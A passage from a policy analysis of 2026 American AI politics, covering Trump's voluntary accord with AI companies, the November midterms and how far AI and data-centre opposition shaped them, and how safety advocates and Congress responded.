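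### Trump's refusal and the September accord

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump rejected the executives' calls for limits. Republican leaders in Congress were also reluctant to impose them. Mike Johnson did not want the House to rush through rules that might help China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, preferred a "light touch", though he was helping to draft a bipartisan bill with safeguards for the riskiest models.

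Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He says passing a broader AI bill before the midterms would be "impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. After news about their models' activity online, the companies' executives promised over lunch at the White House to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Trump also renamed AI "Super Intelligence" because he thought it had a branding problem.

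Policy advisers could claim to have made outside audits a familiar idea, since the Center for AI Policy had put them in its model law in 2024 and the FRONTIER Act included them too. Campaigners could answer that Trump needed to show some concern five weeks before an election. Either may be right, but the accord required little of anyone. Amodei and Altman had already offered to let in outside evaluators, and Nvidia signed despite Huang's views on regulation.

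The simplest explanation for the accord is that the companies needed a response to the incidents, and Trump could accept a promise that left him free to reject measures that would slow AI. The accord is therefore weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind about the danger, though it suggests that Trump no longer thought he could ignore the subject.

### The November election

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to Lau and colleagues, and took the Senate by 56 to 44. Opponents of the AI industry claimed the result as a victory for their side. In *Statement*, Kleinman (2026) said on behalf of the Future of Life Institute that "the pro-human movement is winning". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Alex Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

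Their best evidence is an exit poll, reported by Crowell & Moring, in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in how they voted for Congress. But voters could name several factors, and AI ranked well below others. *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (Bolt, 2026) gives 90% for corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the Iran war and 73% for immigration. When NBC asked voters in October for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centers, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

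Sources also described the exit-poll question differently. Crowell & Moring wrote "AI and data centers", while Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) wrote "AI data centers". Under the first wording, voters who fear extinction and voters who fear higher electricity bills would give the same answer, while the second wording hardly measures fear of AI.

Similar figures from different outlets also do not necessarily confirm one another, because some outlets may have reported the same interviews. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that the firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations. The poll's margin of error was only 0.6 percentage points, but a large sample does not make an ambiguous question any clearer.

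The economy and Trump's unpopularity could explain the Democratic victory without AI. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, and found that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. That may be because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out.

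Some evidence supports the other side. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, describes an August poll of 1,000 Americans. Opponents of local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. However, people who disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them, so the survey cannot show which opinion came first.

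The election can change AI policy even if AI didn't decide it. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks this was not "the AI election", except in certain local races and ballot measures. But he now expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, because Democrats need fewer Republican votes and Republicans have less reason to obey Trump. If he is right, safety advocates would gain a great deal from an election that others won mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

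### Data centres, jobs and catastrophe

Voters made their views on data centres much clearer than their views on catastrophic risk. They approved 39 or 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, depending on the count. In the August survey, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, as did 52% of Republicans.

The researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Some of those people may fear losing control of AI, but the category would also include someone who thinks chatbots are unreliable.

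Candidates raised the same concerns. A Washington Post analysis, cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), found that candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to significantly negative by 2026. Candidates complained about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs. By August, politicians in both parties were racing to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Even Kleinman's victory statement lists AI companions for children, the replacement of workers and unwanted data centres, but doesn't mention extinction.

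Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll also said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning of extinction. That line works as an attack on billionaires even for listeners who doubt the danger. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

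Opposition to data centres may still slow frontier AI. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. People worried about water and noise might then delay the training of powerful models more than any safety law has. But a legislator can satisfy many of those people by making companies pay for their own electricity, and would then have no further reason to require a safety test.

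### Comparing the explanations

The technology's behaviour best fits the timing of the spring and summer episodes, but it explains less about how people responded. In response to Mythos, Hassett suggested reviews like those for medicines, while Sacks wanted to strengthen computer defences before Chinese models caught up. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman wanted to slow down and Trump did not.

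The form of the response is the best argument for the insiders' approach. The government turned to CAISI after Mythos, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act published a detailed draft in June, before the Hugging Face attack. Neither CAISI nor the draft would have been ready if advocates and legislators had waited for an accident. But this preparation did not produce a working review process or a law in 2026.

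The best evidence that campaigning works comes from 2025, when Congress twice dropped federal preemption. This was before Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face, so a coalition could sway legislators without an alarming new model. But the coalition was trying to block a measure, and most of its members cared about issues other than AI safety. In 2026 the electoral pressure again came largely from people outside the safety movement.

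These causes can work together. An incident may persuade an official to act, an adviser may supply the text, and voters may punish the official for ignoring both. Funders still have to decide which kind of work should get additional money, and better evidence could help them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders had prepared institutions and text | Dated drafts or emails showing that officials adopted work done before the incident | Officials wrote their measures from scratch or ignored CAISI's findings |
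| Campaigners had made AI matter to voters | After the same incident, legislators in heavily campaigned districts moved further than similar legislators elsewhere | Both groups moved equally, or moved only on data centres |
| The technology did the work | Governments with few safety advisers or campaigners reacted to the same incidents in the same way | Those governments did little until advocates pressed them |

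Records requests could eventually supply some of the drafts, as they did for Jason Matheny's hiring under Biden. Researchers could test the effect of campaigning by comparing legislators' votes and statements before and after the Hugging Face attack, although groups tend to campaign where they expect to succeed. Britain offers a rougher comparison. It had both a better-funded testing institute than America and a long parliamentary campaign by ControlAI, so if it did no more than other countries after the same incidents, both kinds of advocacy would look less important.

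The new Congress will provide another test of what moves governments. The election and the work already done on bills will deserve more of the credit if Congress passes a frontier safety law without another serious incident, and the technology will deserve more if Congress acts only after one.

### How advocates responded

Few prominent advocates abandoned their strategy after the election. Kleinman kept the Future of Life Institute's broad "pro-human" message. Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Greg Casar, who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

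The Center for AI Safety was more cautious. In its newsletter, *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. They also covered a dispute among advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to make sure the most responsible developers stay ahead. Scott Alexander and Katja Grace were debating related questions that month. The election had improved the prospects for regulation, but advocates still disagreed about what to ask the companies to do.

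In Congress, Lori Trahan changed course more visibly by moving to a floor on state laws. She might advance the revised FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members have joined. They want the caucus to use contacts in industry and the intelligence community to tell Congress quickly what happened when an AI system malfunctions.

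Advocates who prefer to work inside government may have more access in 2027, but the new House majority has its own rivalries. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, advised the group's opponents to build a broad coalition if they were serious about passing AI regulation, which he said would need 60 votes in the Senate.
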